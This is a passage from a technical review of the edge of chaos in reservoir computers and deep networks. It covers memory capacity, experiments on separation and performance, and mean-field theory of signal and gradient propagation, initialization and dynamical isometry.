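where $\hat y_t$ is the readout for delay $k$. A reservoir that reproduces the last ten inputs perfectly and nothing earlier has a capacity of 10.

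### Forgetting, mixing and the limit on capacity

A single linear unit with feedback illustrates how recurrence affects memory. Its activity is $x_t = a\,x_{t-1} + u_t$, where the inputs $u_t$ are random and independent. Each step multiplies the trace of an earlier input by $a$. The squared correlation between the unit's activity and the input from $k$ steps ago is $(1-a^2)\,a^{2k}$. This is also the share of the unit's variance that this input accounts for.

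| Feedback | Steps until a trace halves | Share of present input | Share of input 10 steps ago | Share of input 50 steps ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 19% | 2.3% | below 0.001% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

With feedback of 0.5, the unit loses nearly all trace of an input within a few steps. With 0.99, it retains traces of more than a hundred inputs, but they are summed into one number, and no individual input can be recovered from it. The shares in each row add up to 100% over all delays, so stronger feedback spreads the unit's memory over more inputs without increasing the total.

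A reservoir's many units mix the inputs in different proportions, so a readout can partly separate the inputs again. But the reservoir's total capacity also has a limit. Suppose the targets include nonlinear functions of past inputs, such as the product of the last two, and no two targets correlate. The targets are then perpendicular directions in the space of all possible signals. The signals of $N$ units span at most $N$ dimensions of that space, and the squared correlation of the best readout with a target is the squared length of the target's projection onto those dimensions. These squared lengths add up to at most $N$. Dambre and colleagues established this bound in 2012 and showed that a reservoir attains it if its memory fades and no unit's signal is a weighted sum of the others'.

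The bound implies a trade-off between memory and nonlinearity. If 100 units devote a capacity of 60 to recalling past inputs, at most 40 remains for products and other nonlinear functions. Linear units use all their capacity for recall, while saturating units use some of it for nonlinear computation. If a reservoir already attains the bound, moving it closer to the edge of chaos can only redistribute its capacity, for example towards longer delays. Noise complicates this because a readout cannot use a component of the activity that is smaller than the noise.

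Beyond the edge of chaos, total capacity falls because some of the activity no longer depends on the input. Disturbances also grow while the activity stays bounded, so the dynamics stretch and fold the set of possible states. States from quite different input histories then end up close together, and a smooth readout gives them nearly the same output.

### Experiments that found a peak at the edge

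Legenstein and Maass describe a conflict between two properties a reservoir needs. Fading memory means that its state depends only on recent input, and separation means that different recent inputs lead to different states. Very ordered networks have fading memory but separate inputs weakly, while chaotic networks separate inputs but also amplify irrelevant differences in their starting states.

Nils Bertschinger and Thomas Natschläger measured the balance between the two in 2004. As Legenstein and Maass report, their networks had 250 units with values of +1 or −1, each receiving a shared binary input and connections from four other units with Gaussian weights. The smallest disturbance is one flipped unit. That unit connects to four others on average, so the disturbance spreads if each of them flips with a probability above one quarter and dies out if the probability is lower. Bertschinger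 and Natschläger used this condition to derive a formula for the edge of chaos that includes the effect of the input.

They then took the difference in state caused by different inputs and subtracted, roughly, the difference caused by different starting states. Both are small in ordered networks and large in chaotic ones. The remainder peaked at the edge. Performance also peaked there on a task in which a linear readout had to report whether three consecutive past inputs contained an odd number of high values. The task requires memory, and because no weighted sum of the three inputs can solve it, the network has to supply the nonlinearity. Performance fell as the constant part of the input grew, which the theory did not explain. In related work on threshold networks, *At the Edge of Chaos* (Bertschinger, Natschläger and Legenstein, 2004) proposed a complexity measure that is highest near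 the edge and predicts computational performance well.

Binary reservoirs perform worse when each unit has many inputs, but the performance of analog reservoirs does not depend on the number of inputs per unit. This is because the transition between order and chaos is qualitatively different in the two types of network.

Legenstein and Maass tested more realistic circuits of 540 spiking neurons. They tried 90 combinations of connection reach and strength, with 20 random circuits for each. A linear readout had to assign noisy versions of 80 spike patterns to one of two classes. To find the edge, they delayed a single input spike by half a millisecond, kept all later input and noise identical, and measured how far the circuit's state had diverged 1.5 seconds later. The line where the Lyapunov exponent was zero ran through the region of best performance. The disturbance had to be tiny because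 the effects of large differences persisted at most settings, long after the inputs had become identical again.

Even so, they considered the edge an unsatisfactory predictor. It is a line, whereas good circuits occupied an area of the parameter map. It also does not explain why a circuit performs well or badly. In some maps, the best circuits for one class of tasks lay in a different region from the best circuits for another, so no single line could predict both.

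In *Edge of chaos and prediction of computational performance for neural circuit models*, Legenstein and Maass (2007) proposed testing separation and generalization directly. The separation test counts how many linearly independent states a circuit produces in response to many clearly different inputs. If 100 inputs produce 100 independent states, a linear readout can assign any output to each input. Chaotic circuits pass this test easily, but they also produce independent states for noisy versions of the same input, so a readout trained on some versions fails on others. Good generalization therefore requires that similar inputs produce few independent states. Legenstein and Maass combined the two estimates into a predictor that also covers circuits away from the edge of chaos.

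Boedecker, Obst and colleagues (2011), in *Information processing in echo state networks at the edge of chaos*, looked inside the reservoir for the cause of the peak. They measured how well a unit's past predicts its next state (information storage) and how much one unit's activity adds to the prediction of another's (information transfer). Both were greatest close to the transition. This fits Langton's argument, but the information stored and transferred may not be relevant to a given task.

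### Carroll's counterexamples

In *Mutual Information and the Edge of Chaos in Reservoir Computers*, Carroll (2019) tested whether the peak persists when the type of unit changes. The task used the Lorenz system, three coupled equations in x, y and z with chaotic solutions. The reservoir received x and had to reproduce z. Carroll simulated 100-unit reservoirs with four types of unit, using 6,000 random parameter settings for each type, and measured the driven exponent.

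For tanh units and one of the other types, the lowest errors occurred close to the point of instability. For the remaining two types they occurred further away, and Carroll could not say whether those networks were at the edge, since nobody has defined how close a network must be. Some of the largest errors also occurred near the edge. He concluded that for some types of unit, being close to the edge is necessary for the best performance, but never sufficient. For three of the four types, the signals became more complex towards the edge, as measured by their entropy. But the error was lowest when the readout was as complex as the target, so additional complexity could also increase the error.

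*Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?* (Carroll, 2020) presents two reservoirs whose performance worsens as they approach instability.

A reservoir can stop being a faithful image of the system that drives it. The Lorenz system has Lyapunov exponents of about 0.9, 0 and −14.6, which give its attractor a dimension of 2.06 by the method described earlier. A reservoir that follows the system closely has the same dimension. But the calculation uses the exponents of the reservoir and the input combined. If the reservoir's largest exponent rises to −2, it becomes the third largest overall, and the dimension increases to about 2.45. The reservoir's activity then contains structure that the input does not have, and the error grows.

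In the other case, the reservoir becomes too slow. Carroll drove it with a rapidly changing signal from a three-variable map. As the exponent approached zero, the reservoir's memory lengthened and it lost the high frequencies that the target contained. The single unit in the table shows the same effect, since with feedback of 0.99 the present input accounts for only 2% of the activity. When Carroll gave the same reservoir the more slowly varying Lorenz signal, it performed best at the edge of stability.

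Carroll searched for parameters that would produce such cases, so they show that exceptions exist but not how common they are. His units were also polynomials, whose activity can grow without limit. At the boundary, the activity of such reservoirs diverges to infinity instead of becoming chaotic. In these simulations, a brief episode of local instability was enough to cause divergence while the largest exponent was still negative. Carroll therefore prefers the term "edge of stability". The counterexamples leave open what happens at a true edge of chaos, but the mismatch of speed should arise there as well, since any network with an exponent near zero recovers slowly.

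### Computing on the chaotic side

In the studies so far, the best reservoirs are at the edge of chaos or on its ordered side. Schuecker and colleagues also found that memory peaks before chaos begins, and *Optimal short-term memory before the edge of chaos* (2019) reports the same for driven random networks. Toyoizumi and Abbott (2011), in *Beyond the edge of chaos*, calculated how well a readout from a small share of the units can reconstruct a weak external input, and reached a different conclusion.

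Such a signal needs amplification, and a network amplifies it most and retains it longest near the edge. Performance drops steeply on the ordered side, so good performance requires precise tuning. For tanh and similar response curves, which are symmetric about zero and saturate, performance declines much more slowly on the chaotic side. A designer who cannot set the gain exactly would therefore do better to err towards chaos, although the optimum remains at the edge.

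Similarly, *Taming the chaos gently* reports that networks learning to generate a target signal had the lowest error after training when their initial gain was just above 1. Such networks start out chaotic but may no longer be chaotic when they perform the task.

### Separability and smoothness

*Driven criticality links universal computation and optimal representations* (Roig, Muñoz and Morales, 2026) gives the most complete explanation so far of why performance should peak at the edge. It starts from a theorem by Sugiura and colleagues about universality, the ability of a fixed reservoir to approximate any continuous function of its input history when only the readout changes. The theorem allows polynomial readouts and applies to reservoirs in continuous time, and Roig and colleagues extended it to discrete time.

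According to the theorem, a reservoir is universal exactly when it has the neighbourhood separation property. A reservoir has this property if any two different input sequences have neighbourhoods small enough that the reservoir maps them to regions of state space that do not touch. Two sequences are close if their recent values are similar, and differences in the distant past matter less. A network without recurrence lacks the property because it maps all sequences with the same last value to the same state.

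The property concerns infinitely fine distinctions, so no simulation can verify it. Roig and colleagues therefore introduced a neighbourhood separability index. They take two groups of input sequences, A and B, that are close but do not overlap, and run each sequence through the reservoir. The result is two clouds of states with centres $m_A$ and $m_B$ and radii $r_A$ and $r_B$. The margin between the clouds is

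$$\Delta_{AB} = \lVert m_A - m_B \rVert - (r_A + r_B).$$

If the centres are 1.0 apart and the radii are 0.3 and 0.4, the margin is 0.3. With radii of 0.6 and 0.7, it would be −0.3, so the clouds may overlap. The index is the average margin over many pairs, with negative margins counted as zero.

Roig and colleagues drove a reservoir of 2,000 tanh units with weak input ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) from the Lorenz system and varied the strength of the recurrent connections. The index was negligible when the driven exponent was strongly negative, peaked when the exponent was just below zero, and collapsed when the reservoir became unstable. They used linear readouts to predict the next input, recall an earlier one, and compute an average of past inputs weighted toward recent ones. They scored each readout by its worst error on the test sequences because the theorem limits the worst error, not the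 average. Error on all three tasks was lowest in the same narrow window where the index peaked. When the reservoir received its own predictions as input, it also forecast the Lorenz series furthest ahead near this peak.

Separation alone would favour a reservoir that magnifies every difference, so Roig and colleagues combined it with a limit that Stringer and colleagues derived in 2019 from work on the visual cortex of mice. One finds the directions in state space along which the activity varies and ranks them by variance. In many systems the variance of the $n$th direction falls roughly as $n^{-\mu}$. A small exponent $\mu$ means that the activity makes substantial use of many dimensions, which gives a linear readout more to work with. But if the variance falls too slowly, the state cannot be a smooth function of the input, and tiny changes in the input cause disproportionate changes in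 the state. For inputs that vary in $d$ dimensions, smoothness requires

$$\mu \geq 1 + \frac{2}{d}.$$

The limit on the exponent is 2 for two-dimensional input and approaches 1 for input of very high dimension. Roig and colleagues give a limit of about 1.95 for the Lorenz attractor, which has slightly more than two dimensions. An exponent of 1.95 means that the tenth direction has about 1% of the variance of the first. The researchers measured an exponent close to 1.95 where the separability index was positive. So near the edge, the reservoir used about as many dimensions as a smooth representation allows.

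This is stronger evidence than another performance peak, because neither the index nor the spectrum is defined in terms of a task. But the test is narrow. The main simulations used one representative network of tanh units, and all the input came from a single chaotic system. In the test of the three tasks, the input was weak, so the driven reservoir behaved much as it would without input. The theorem concerns polynomial readouts, while the simulations used linear ones. Reservoirs outside the window may also have the exact separation property, but at too fine a scale to be useful. The margin is an absolute distance, so unless one normalizes the states first, it is small whenever the activity is small, as with weak input and weak recurrence.

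The result is also hard to reconcile with Carroll's first mechanism. A driven exponent just below zero should fall between the exponents of the Lorenz system and raise the dimension of the reservoir's activity, yet the tanh reservoir performed best there. Overlapping exponents are evidently not always harmful, and neither study establishes when they are.

The smoothness limit is useful for comparing artificial networks with brains because researchers can measure the variance spectrum in neural recordings as well as in the networks. However, a spectrum near the limit would show only that a representation is broad and smooth. Mechanisms other than closeness to chaos could also produce such a spectrum.

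### Tasks that favour the edge

The case for operating at the edge of chaos is strongest for tasks that require a reservoir to hold inputs over many steps and combine them, provided that the units saturate and the input changes slowly enough for the reservoir to follow. Examples are the parity task, the classification of spike patterns and the Lorenz tasks with tanh units. Reservoirs further into the ordered phase do better on fast targets and on tasks that need only the last few inputs, where long memory adds interference from older ones. If the signal is weak and the readout noisy, the edge is again best, and being slightly chaotic reduces performance less than being too stable.

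Recent publications still disagree about how general the edge-of-chaos hypothesis is. The tutorial *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) accepts Carroll's conclusion that it is not universally valid, and *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) describes the edge as favourable for some tasks. *Design principles for optoelectronic light-scattering reservoir computing at the edge of chaos* (2026) instead presents its optical reservoir as the third kind of hardware to confirm the hypothesis, after ion-gating and spin-wave reservoirs, and infers a design rule for any material. Agreement between three materials shows that the effect does not depend on the hardware, but not that it holds for every task. The exponent in the optical study also describes the autonomous reservoir, and it may differ when the reservoir is processing a signal.

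Results from reservoirs also do not imply that one distance from chaos would suit every task in the cortex, which has to track fast signals as well as integrate slow ones.

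## How signals pass through deep random networks

A reservoir keeps its random connections. Training changes every weight of a deep network, but the initial random weights still matter. If they erase the differences between inputs on the way forward, or the error signals on the way back, the network cannot learn. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, adapted mean-field theory to feedforward networks and found an edge of chaos there too. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, used the theory to predict how deep a network can be and still be trainable.

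### The size of a signal

In a fully connected network, every unit receives the outputs of all units in the layer below. The summed input to unit $i$ of layer $l$ is

$$h_i^l = \sum_j W_{ij}^l\,\phi(h_j^{l-1}) + b_i^l,$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function, the curve that turns a unit's summed input into its output, and $b_i^l$ is the unit's bias, a constant that does not depend on the network's input. Before training, each weight is an independent Gaussian draw with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of units in the layer below. Each bias is a draw with variance $\sigma_b^2$. The number $\sigma_w$ corresponds to the gain $g$ of a recurrent network.

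Let $q^l$ be the average of $(h_i^l)^2$ over the units of layer $l$, a measure of the signal's size. As in the recurrent model, the summed inputs in a wide layer follow a Gaussian distribution, here with variance $q^l$. The weights contribute $\sigma_w^2$ times the mean squared output of the layer below, and the biases add $\sigma_b^2$:

$$q^l = \sigma_w^2\,\big\langle \phi(\sqrt{q^{l-1}}\,z)^2 \big\rangle + \sigma_b^2.$$

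Here $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable and the brackets denote an average over it. No individual weight appears in the equation, so all wide networks with the same two variances change a signal's size in the same way.

For tanh units with $\sigma_w^2 = 1.76$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$, a signal of size 1 shrinks to 0.74, 0.65, 0.61 and 0.59 in the next four layers and settles at 0.57. A signal that starts below 0.57 grows to the same value. This fixed point, $q^*$, depends only on the two variances and the activation function. In simulations of tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer, Poole and colleagues found close agreement with the equation, and the size often settled within four layers. A deep tanh network therefore soon loses information about the strength of its input, and any information it keeps about the input must be in the pattern of activity.

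### Two inputs and the growth factor

Two inputs produce two patterns of activity in each layer. Their correlation $c^l$ is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Once both signals have reached the size $q^*$, the correlation changes from layer to layer according to

$$c^l = \frac{1}{q^*}\Big[\sigma_w^2\,\langle \phi(u_1)\,\phi(u_2)\rangle + \sigma_b^2\Big],$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are Gaussian variables with variance $q^*$ and correlation $c^{l-1}$. The biases make the patterns more alike, because both inputs meet the same biases. The nonlinear activation function makes them less alike.

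Identical inputs stay identical, so $c = 1$ is always a fixed point. Whether nearly identical inputs also converge on it depends on how a layer changes a small difference. If the two patterns differ by a small amount $d_j$ in unit $j$, the difference in unit $i$ of the next layer is $\sum_j W_{ij}\,\phi'(h_j)\,d_j$. When one squares this sum and averages over the random weights, the cross terms vanish. For a random disturbance, the mean squared difference is then multiplied by

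$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\,\big\langle \phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2 \big\rangle.$$

The mean squared difference between two patterns of size $q^*$ is $2q^*(1-c)$, so the growth factor $\chi_1$ is also the factor by which $1-c$ changes near perfect correlation, which is the slope of the correlation map at $c = 1$. With $g$ in place of $\sigma_w$, $\chi_1 = 1$ is the condition that Molgedey, Schuchhardt and Schuster found for chaos in noisy recurrent networks with discrete time steps.

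If $\chi_1$ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and the correlation between any two inputs approaches 1. In the limit of infinite depth, the network gives the same output for every input. If $\chi_1$ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and in a tanh network the correlation settles at a value below 1 that does not depend on its starting value. Two nearly identical photographs therefore end up no more alike than two unrelated ones. Both phases destroy information about which inputs resemble each other.

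An advantage of the chaotic phase is that deep networks in it can compute very complicated functions of simple inputs. Poole and colleagues fed in a set of inputs that formed a circle and followed its image through the layers. In the chaotic phase, each layer multiplies the length of this curve by $\sqrt{\chi_1}$, and the curve keeps bending, so its total length and total curvature grow exponentially with depth. In a network with a single hidden layer, the length can grow only as the square root of the number of units, after scaling for width. These results do not show whether training can find a useful function.

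For tanh, the condition $\chi_1 = 1$ defines a line of critical settings. *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) gives a procedure for computing it. The line begins at $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ with no biases and passes through $\sigma_w^2 = 1.76$ at $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 2.15$ at $\sigma_b^2 = 0.15$. Larger biases saturate more units, as noise does in a recurrent network, so the weights must be larger to keep $\chi_1 = 1$.

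### The depth scale

Close to its fixed point, the correlation covers a constant fraction of the remaining distance in each layer. The distance therefore falls as $e^{-l/\xi_c}$, where $\xi_c$ is the depth scale. In the ordered phase

$$\xi_c = -\frac{1}{\ln \chi_1},$$

which is about 9.5 layers for a growth factor of 0.9 and about 100 layers for 0.99. At $\chi_1 = 1$ it is infinite. In the chaotic phase the same formula applies, but with the slope of the correlation map at the new fixed point in place of $\chi_1$.

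The table shows four settings for tanh networks with $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$, from numerical solutions of the equations.

| Weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ | Growth factor | Final correlation | Depth scale (layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.37 | 0.90 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 1.71 | 0.99 | 1 | 100 |
| 1.76 | 1.00 | 1 | infinite |
| 2.41 | 1.12 | 0.49 | 13 |

The depth scale falls quickly on both sides of the edge of chaos. At a weight variance 3% below the critical value, it is only about 100 layers.

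The signal's size converges to its fixed point over a separate depth scale, which stays short for tanh even at the edge of chaos. At $\sigma_w^2 = 1.76$, each layer roughly halves the remaining distance. This fast convergence justifies treating the size as constant in the correlation map.

### Gradients on the way back

Training changes each weight according to the gradient, the derivative of the network's error with respect to that weight. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, starts at the output and works backwards. If $\delta_i^l$ is the derivative of the error with respect to $h_i^l$, then

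$$\delta_i^l = \phi'(h_i^l)\sum_j W_{ji}^{l+1}\,\delta_j^{l+1}.$$

The same slopes and weights multiply a small disturbance as it travels forward. If all layers have the same width, squaring and averaging as before shows that the mean squared value of $\delta$ is again multiplied by $\chi_1$ per layer.

Gradients therefore vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Over 100 layers, a growth factor of 0.9 per layer reduces the mean squared gradient to about 0.003% of its value at the output, and a factor of 1.12 multiplies it by roughly 80,000. Researchers had known about vanishing gradients since the early 1990s. In this theory, they are the backward counterpart of inputs becoming indistinguishable, because changing an early layer's weights can hardly affect the output if the output hardly depends on that layer's activity.

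The derivation assumes that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass, which is strictly false because they are the same weights. Schoenholz and colleagues therefore measured the gradients directly in random networks with 240 layers of 300 units, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The gradients shrank or grew exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at rates close to those predicted. The deviations were near the critical point, and the researchers attributed them mainly to the networks' finite size.

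Learning also requires that similar examples produce similar gradients, since otherwise each example moves the weights in a different direction. Schoenholz and colleagues show that the covariance between the gradients of two inputs decays over the depth scale $\xi_c$.

### Where training fails

These results suggest that a network can be trained only if its depth is not much greater than its depth scale. Schoenholz and colleagues tested this on networks of 10 to 300 layers, with $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$ and weight variances from 1 to 4. They trained the networks on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using two optimization algorithms and running for 200 to 14,000 steps.

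The networks trained up to a depth of about $6\xi_c$, which the table puts at 57 layers for a weight variance of 1.37 and about 600 for 1.71. This boundary had the same shape for both datasets, both algorithms and all training times, and networks closer to the edge of chaos appeared to learn faster. The factor of six is an empirical fit that Schoenholz and colleagues could not explain. It means that networks can still train when the signal shrinks by a factor of about 400, but not much more.

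Dropout, which silences a different random selection of units for each input, provides a sharper test. Two identical inputs then produce slightly different patterns, so perfect correlation is no longer a fixed point, and the depth scale $\xi_c$ is finite at every setting. For the size of the gradients, however, dropout acts only like a slightly larger weight variance, so a designer can still keep them stable. Even so, silencing just 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and the limit followed $\xi_c$ at all three dropout rates tested. This is good evidence that stable gradients are not enough and that a network also has to preserve the similarity between inputs.

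Hayou and colleagues trained networks of 200 layers with 300 units each. On MNIST, tanh networks that started at the edge of chaos classified 97% of test images correctly after 100 passes through the data, while those that started in the ordered phase stayed at 10%, which is chance. On CIFAR10 the figures were 44% and 10%. The ordered networks had a depth scale of only about one layer, so the comparison shows that networks this deep fail to train when they start far into the ordered phase, but not how close to the edge they need to start.

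Schoenholz and colleagues describe their limit on depth as universal. Their experiments support this across datasets and training algorithms, but only for fully connected networks. Their theory also does not cover activation functions without an upper bound, such as ReLU, the most popular one at the time.

### ReLU and He initialization

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs zero when its summed input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. On average half of the units in a random layer are active. The mean squared output is therefore $q/2$, the mean squared slope is $\tfrac12$, and the two key equations become

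$$q^l = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\,q^{l-1} + \sigma_b^2, \qquad \chi_1 = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}.$$

For ReLU, the growth factor is 1 when $\sigma_w^2 = 2$. Each layer then adds $\sigma_b^2$ to the signal's size, so the size stays bounded only if $\sigma_b^2 = 0$. ReLU therefore has a single critical point, at $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0$, whereas tanh has a critical line. At this point every signal keeps its initial size. When $\sigma_w^2 > 2$, signals grow without limit.

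Engineers were already using this setting. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) had recommended zero biases and a weight variance of $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of connections into a unit. A layer of ReLU units multiplies the variance of its input by $\tfrac12 n$ times the weight variance, so a weight variance of $2/n$ keeps the signal variance constant. A similar calculation covers the gradients. Hayou and colleagues pointed out that these values are also the critical point, although the derivation considered only the size of signals, not their correlations.

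The scheme replaced Xavier initialization, which Glorot and Bengio had derived in 2010 for linear units and which gives a weight variance of $1/n$. For tanh units without biases, this variance puts the network at the end point of the critical line. For ReLU units, it halves the squared signal in every layer. Kaiming He and colleagues compared the two methods on image classifiers with ReLU units. With 22 layers, both networks trained, but the one with the larger weights started to improve earlier. With 30 layers, the network with Xavier initialization stalled completely and its gradients vanished, while the other one trained. With 14 layers, the final error rates were almost the same, 33.8% and 33.9%, so the choice had less effect on final performance than on whether and how soon deep networks learned.

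The 22-layer result does not fit the rule of six depth scales, since a growth factor of 0.5 gives a depth scale of 1.4 layers and thus a limit of about 9. The reason may be that overly small weights lose less information in ReLU networks without biases than in tanh networks. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without biases by a constant rescales its activity but leaves the correlation between two inputs unchanged. Overly small weights therefore weaken the signal without making inputs more alike any faster. He and colleagues also used convolutional networks, in which units share weights and respond to small patches of the image, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

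Critical initialization, which sets the growth factor $\chi_1$ to 1, is useful only if the size of the signal is also stable, and with some activation functions it is not. Price, Daultry Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations*, studied a ReLU that outputs zero until its input exceeds a positive threshold, which saves computation because few units are active. At $\chi_1 = 1$, the fixed point of the signal's size is stable only from below. In a network of finite width, random fluctuations soon carry the size above the fixed point, after which it grows exponentially with depth. Very deep networks of this kind were almost impossible to train when most units output zero. Capping the units' output restored stability, and fully connected networks with 85% of their activations at zero then matched the accuracy of ordinary ReLU networks.

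### Convergence at the edge of chaos

Even at the edge of chaos, the correlation between two inputs creeps towards 1. A growth factor of 1 means that the correlation map has a slope of exactly 1 at $c = 1$, but the map is curved and lies slightly above the line on which correlations would stay the same. Each layer therefore makes the inputs a little more alike. With $\lambda = 1 - c$ for the remaining difference, Hayou and colleagues derive

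$$\lambda^{l+1} \approx \lambda^l - \frac{(\lambda^l)^2}{\beta} \ \text{(tanh)}, \qquad \lambda^{l+1} \approx \lambda^l - 0.30\,(\lambda^l)^{3/2}\ \text{(ReLU)},$$

where $\beta$ depends on the position along the critical line and is about 6 at $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$. The smaller the difference, the smaller the share of it that a layer removes. As a result, the difference falls as $\beta/l$ for tanh and as about $44/l^2$ for ReLU, and neither decline is exponential.

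The next table follows two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.6, so the difference starts at 0.4. The tanh networks have $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$.

| Layers | tanh, growth factor 0.9 | tanh, edge of chaos | ReLU, critical point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.000008 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 0.006 | 0.00004 |

After 10 layers, the inputs have become more alike in the critical ReLU network than in the ordered tanh network. The advantage of the edge of chaos appears only in deeper networks, and in shallow ones the activation function can matter more.

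Hayou and colleagues argue that smooth activation functions should therefore suit very deep networks better than ReLU. In their 200-layer networks on MNIST, tanh reached 90% accuracy after 10 passes through the data and ReLU reached 67%. After 100 passes, the figures were 97% and 94%. These results are consistent with the slower convergence for tanh, but the two functions differ in other ways that could also affect training.

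The position along the tanh line matters too. Smaller biases increase $\beta$ and slow the convergence, but they also shrink the activity towards zero. As a compromise, Hayou and colleagues suggest choosing the biases so that $\beta$ roughly equals the number of layers. For 200 layers, this rule gives $\sigma_b = 0.022$, and the best value in a numerical search was 0.020. For 50 layers, the rule gives 0.030, and the search found 0.040.

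### Conditions for the theory

The theory is exact only for infinitely wide layers, where the summed inputs are Gaussian and the averages do not fluctuate. In a real network, both maps hold only approximately, and the errors can accumulate with depth. *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks* (2022) designs activation functions for which it claims the edge of chaos is exact at any width.

The weights also have to be independent random draws, which is true only before the first training step. Training adjusts all the weights using the same data, which makes them depend on one another. The growth factor at initialization therefore describes the network at the start of training, and a network that starts at $\chi_1 = 1$ may not stay there.

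## Initialization in practice and what modern architectures change

A growth factor of 1 preserves the squared length of a disturbance only on average over directions, so the network can still greatly stretch some directions and shrink others. Engineers have dealt with this by choosing special random weights and by changing the architecture so that the choice of weights matters less.

### Dynamical isometry

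A Jacobian maps a small sphere of disturbances to an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's semi-axes relative to the sphere's radius. In a wide network of $L$ layers, the mean squared singular value of the input-output Jacobian is $\chi_1^L$, which is 1 at the edge of chaos. The mean can be 1 even if the network shrinks disturbances in many directions. For example, if a network multiplied squared lengths by 1.99 in half of the directions and by 0.01 in the rest, differences between inputs along the second half would shrink to a tenth of their size. Backpropagated errors would also shrink this much in half of the directions, because a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values.

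Dynamical isometry is the stronger condition that every singular value is close to 1. The network then roughly preserves the length of every small disturbance and the angles between disturbances. In a recurrent network, this corresponds to all the Lyapunov exponents being near zero, not only the largest.

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated the singular values of wide random networks at the edge of chaos. They compared Gaussian weights with orthogonal ones. An orthogonal weight matrix is a random rotation times a constant, so it stretches all directions equally and only the activation function can distort the signal. They worked out the formulas for ReLU and for hard tanh, which has a slope of 1 between −1 and 1 and is flat outside. If $p$ is the fraction of units on the sloped part, the largest squared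 singular value in a deep network is approximately

$$\frac{e\,L}{p}\ \text{(Gaussian)}, \qquad \frac{1-p}{p}\,e\,L\ \text{(orthogonal)}.$$

For 200 layers, the formulas give the following values. The mean is 1 in every case.

| Activation function | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU ($p$ = 0.5) | 1,090 | 540 |
| Hard tanh ($p$ = 0.995) | 550 | 2.7 |

ReLU networks cannot reach isometry because half of their units are always inactive. An inactive unit blocks any small disturbance, so the weights must double the squared length of what gets through to keep the average squared gain at 1. Over many layers, disturbances in some directions disappear and others grow, even with orthogonal weights. Hard tanh and tanh networks can reach isometry because moving along the critical line towards small biases shrinks the signal, which leaves more units on the linear part of the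 activation function. Isometry over $L$ layers requires the fraction $p$ of units on this part to be about $1 - 1/L$, so a very deep isometric network is almost linear when training begins.

To test whether isometry affects learning, Pennington and colleagues trained networks of 200 layers with 400 units each on CIFAR10. All of them started with an average growth factor of $\chi_1 = 1$, and each type used its own best learning rate. Orthogonal tanh networks with a weight variance of 1.05 learned orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks. Tanh networks at this variance are nearly linear, and choosing orthogonal or Gaussian weights affected their speed much more than the choice of training algorithm did. At a weight variance of 2, orthogonal weights hardly helped, as the theory predicts. Since $\chi_1$ was the same in every network, training clearly depends on something else as well.

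Lechao Xiao and colleagues extended the approach to convolutional networks in 2018. They constructed random convolutions that preserve vector length and used them to train 10,000-layer networks without residual connections or normalization.

### Residual connections and normalization

Most modern networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that $x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l)$, where $F$ is the usual combination of weights and activation function. Yang and Schoenholz showed in *Mean field residual networks* (2017) that these connections can make signals and gradients grow or decay more slowly than exponentially.

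A residual layer computes $x + F(x)$, so its Jacobian is the identity plus the Jacobian of $F$. Averaging over random weights with mean zero removes the cross terms, so the growth factor is 1 plus a positive contribution from $F$. Gradients therefore no longer vanish on average, and their growth depends on how that contribution changes with depth. In a tanh network, each layer adds to the running total $x$, which pushes later units onto the flat parts of their curves and shrinks the contributions. With ReLU and no normalization, the contributions stay constant and growth remains exponential.

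Batch normalization gives each unit's summed input a mean of zero and a variance of one across a batch of training examples. This stabilizes the signal's size but not the gradients. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang et al., 2019) showed that in networks without residual connections, batch normalization itself causes gradients to explode exponentially with depth. Changing the weight variance cannot prevent this, because normalization cancels the change of scale. Making the network nearly linear weakens the explosion but does not eliminate it.

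The combination works well when normalization acts only on the input to $F$. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, analyses layer normalization, which rescales the activities within one layer for each input separately. Every block of the network then adds about the same amount to the running total, so the total's mean square grows in proportion to the number of blocks $b$. Normalization divides by this growing size, and the contribution of block $b$ to the growth factor falls as $\zeta/b$, with $\zeta$ a constant that depends on the weights. Multiplying the factors gives

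$$\prod_{k=1}^{b}\left(1+\frac{\zeta}{k}\right) \sim b^{\,\zeta}.$$

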